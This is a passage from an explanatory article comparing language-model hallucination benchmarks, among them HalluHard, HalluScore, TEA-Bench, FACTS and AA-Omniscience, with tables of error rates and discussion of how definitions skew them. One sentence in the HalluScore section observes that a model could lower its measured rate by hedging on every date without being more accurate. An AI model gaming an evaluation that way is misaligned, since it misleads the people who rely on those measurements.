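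This judge works from the sources' full text, while SAFE uses search snippets. To test the judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took about ten hours, because they had to understand the papers first. The students agreed on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the verdicts about content. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content verdicts, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE.

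These percentages are not corrected for chance. If 80% of the claims in the sample had unsupported content, as is typical of answers to research questions without search, chance agreement would be 68%, and 87.9% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.62. The judge's lead over SAFE on content is only about seven claims. HalluHard does not report a comparison with human labels for legal or medical answers.

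Other automatic checkers mostly err by rejecting good claims. If HalluHard's judge made only that kind of mistake, a measured rate of 30% could correspond to a true rate of about 18%.

### Results from early 2026

The researchers used 100 opening questions from each of the three citation domains and checked up to five random claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per domain for each model. For programming they used all 200 questions. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed, except in the programming column, which shows the percentage of answers:

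| Model | Search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | no | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
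| DeepSeek Reasoner | no | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | no | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

The researchers left out Gemini with search because the judge could not open the links it returned.

Search greatly reduced failures on research and medical questions. It had no measurable effect for GPT-5.2 on legal questions or for Opus on programming, where the small increases could be chance. Search also reversed the ranking of these two models in the three citation domains. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Opus without search (61% against 71%) but more often with it (46% against 31%).

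The instruction to cite sources forces a model without search to produce titles, years and case numbers from memory that it might otherwise have left out. Models tend to guess such details, so the rates without search don't mean that most of what these assistants say is false.

Sampling five claims per answer keeps long answers from dominating the results. Fan and colleagues argue that it also makes it possible to compare models that make few claims with models that make many. But as with FActScore, a model that states only safe facts would still get a better score.

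Larger models did better. The average error rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Reasoning before answering helped some models but not others. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073.

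### Real sources, wrong contents

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or the reference is wrong, or because a real source doesn't say what the answer claims. In the researchers' example, an answer correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but says the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper says its questions must have answers that do not change over time. Looking up only the paper's title would not reveal this error.

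Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for research questions, but a claim with an invented source usually fails both checks. Subtracting the reference failures from the total leaves the claims whose source is correctly cited but doesn't support them. The last two columns are calculated this way from the published rates:

| Model | All failures | Faulty reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Unsupported share of correctly referenced claims |
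|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% | 24% |

Search removed most of the faulty references for both models, but for GPT-5.2 the share of claims that misreport a real source hardly changed. Many claims that would have had a faulty reference now had a correct one, but the source often still didn't support what the claim said.

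One reason may be that the models could not open the PDF files their searches found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that has only an abstract or a snippet can cite the paper correctly and still guess its sample size. HalluHard also reports that Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which more often cited papers. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from citing pages it could read.

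Users are less likely to notice a misreported paper than an invented one, because they have to read the paper to find the error rather than just click on the link.

### Errors over three turns

In the three citation domains, the failure rate rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues explain this by the conversation history. Each answer becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model may build on its own mistakes. Among research questions, they counted how many incorrect references from the first answer came back later:

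| Model, without search | Incorrect references in first answers | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |

Models do repeat wrong references, but Opus rarely did. An earlier error could also harm later answers without being repeated word for word, and this count would not include those cases.

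The follow-up questions are another possible cause. The instruction for legal conversations requires a question that is "specific and focused", so later questions may depend on more obscure details than the first. Models may also give their most certain facts first, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues concluded about longer biographies, leaving less certain ones for later turns.

In programming, the failure rate fell instead. These conversations tended to start with a broad request, such as building a whole program, and then narrow to one function or one slow query, which leaves the model fewer chances to invent something. This suggests that the user's request matters at least as much as the number of turns. Researchers could separate the two causes by correcting the errors in the first answer, keeping the same follow-up question and checking whether the second answer improves.

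### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to find out when models guess. The questions were about real but little-known things, such as the dimensions of the painting "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, or invented ones, such as the height of "Mount Everbriar". For artworks and research papers, the questions had the same wording whether the item was real or invented.

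Models abstained more often on invented items and gave more wrong answers about real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a real painting leaves enough trace in the training data to look familiar, but not enough for the model to know its dimensions. A guess then has some chance of being right, and Kalai and colleagues expect models to guess in that situation. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more when it reasoned first, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

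### Why 30% in 2026 is not 30% in 2020

In the 2020 study, about 30% of fine-tuned GPT-2's replies on seen topics contained knowledge that annotators did not accept as correct. The figure for Opus 4.5 with search on HalluHard is also about 30%. In 2021, Facebook's best retrieval system had errors in only 7.9% of its replies. From these numbers alone, one would conclude that assistants have not improved in six years, or have become worse.

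The GPT-5 models' error rate depends heavily on the test. Without search, it can be about 1% on LongFact, but for the full-sized model it is 65% to 72% on HalluHard. HalluHard's questions cover little-cited papers and the details of court cases. LongFact's cover well-documented topics, and the chat topics of *Wizard of Wikipedia* were easier still, since each had its own Wikipedia article.

HalluHard also counts single claims, from answers that may contain dozens, whereas the 2020 and 2021 annotators judged whole replies, usually a sentence or two. If each claim had a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, 83% of answers would have at least one failure among five sampled claims (1 − 0.7⁵). Real errors cluster, so the actual share is probably lower, but counting by reply would still give Opus a much higher error rate.

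Finally, the earlier annotators asked whether a reply was true, so a true statement with the wrong source passed in 2020 but would fail now. A fair comparison would need the old and new models to answer the same questions, with the same annotators and the same unit. HalluHard can't provide that comparison because GPT-2 could not have supplied usable citations.

### Partly wrong and hedged answers

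Even studies from the same year treat a half-right answer differently. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) had people label 17 models' answers to Arabic questions. They and their contributors began with 1,500 questions about common false beliefs, names, numbers, rare facts and things nobody can answer. They kept mostly those that had made models hallucinate and added some they had not tested on any model, for a final set of 827. Names and numbers were an obvious choice because they had triggered hallucinations most often in an earlier study.

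HalluScore's main count treats an answer as non-hallucinated if it gets the main question right but adds invented facts, though the answer also gets a "partial hallucination" label. An answer that correctly names a company's founder but adds a wrong founding year would therefore count as non-hallucinated. The 2020 annotators would have given it zero for correctness, and FActScore would give it half credit. HalluHard's judge would fail the claim about the year, or the whole statement if the software had extracted it as one claim.

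HalluHard is stricter on partial support and more lenient on hedging. Its judge does not count an answer as a hallucination if the assistant says it is unsure or needs to check a source, and the extraction step is meant to skip such remarks. This is reasonable for honest admissions of ignorance, but a model could also lower its hallucination rate by expressing doubt about every date, even if its dates were no more accurate.

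A test of emotional-support conversations shows how much the measured hallucination rate can depend on the definition. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had nine models talk with a simulated user in distress for up to 15 turns, with or without tools such as maps, weather reports and Wikipedia. It counted a factual detail as a hallucination if it came from neither the user nor a tool, even if it was true. Without tools, 71.2% of the factual content from Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter model counted as hallucinated, compared with 11.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The small model is unlikely to know more than the large one, but it stated facts less often, in 52% of its responses compared with 79%.

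With tools, the large model's rate fell to 31.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 64.9% to 21.0%. Some of this drop follows from the definition, since a fact the model could already state without tools counts as supported once a tool returns it.

### What the laboratories report

Developers' own figures are usually much lower than HalluHard's. According to AIgazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reported that 0.8% of the Thinking version's claims were incorrect on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and that 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. These two figures are compatible, since a 0.8% error rate per claim would produce an error in about 5.5% of responses if each response had seven claims and errors were independent.

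OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses harder conversations, in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures how often the new model's response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the fastest settings. OpenAI warns that these error rates are much higher than in everyday use. It does not specify in this section of the card whether the models could search the web, so it is difficult to tell whether the improvement came from better knowledge or better retrieval.

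The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with Astra. According to its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI first gave the new rate as 4.2% in its launch post, changed it to 2% later the same day, and then changed it back. OpenAI states in the post that its scores are the maximum at any reasoning effort, according to Fortune (2026), which for an error rate presumably means the lowest. Users on faster settings may therefore see more errors. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that the system card does not always explain properly how OpenAI ran its tests.

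Google's FACTS benchmark reports accuracy instead of errors, with separate parts for questions without search and tasks with it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores:

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two parts contain different questions, so the difference between the columns is not the effect of search alone. Opus's 30.6% also doesn't mean it was wrong on the other 69.4%. The same model left about a third of the questions unanswered in Kalai and colleagues' test on SimpleQA.

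The AA-Omniscience test, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures accuracy and hallucination separately. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. The Decoder reported rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but it still answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly (0.86 × 43%).

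When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, its benchmark scores rose but developers complained of more hallucinations, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark). The complaints were first impressions within hours of the release, not a measured error rate.
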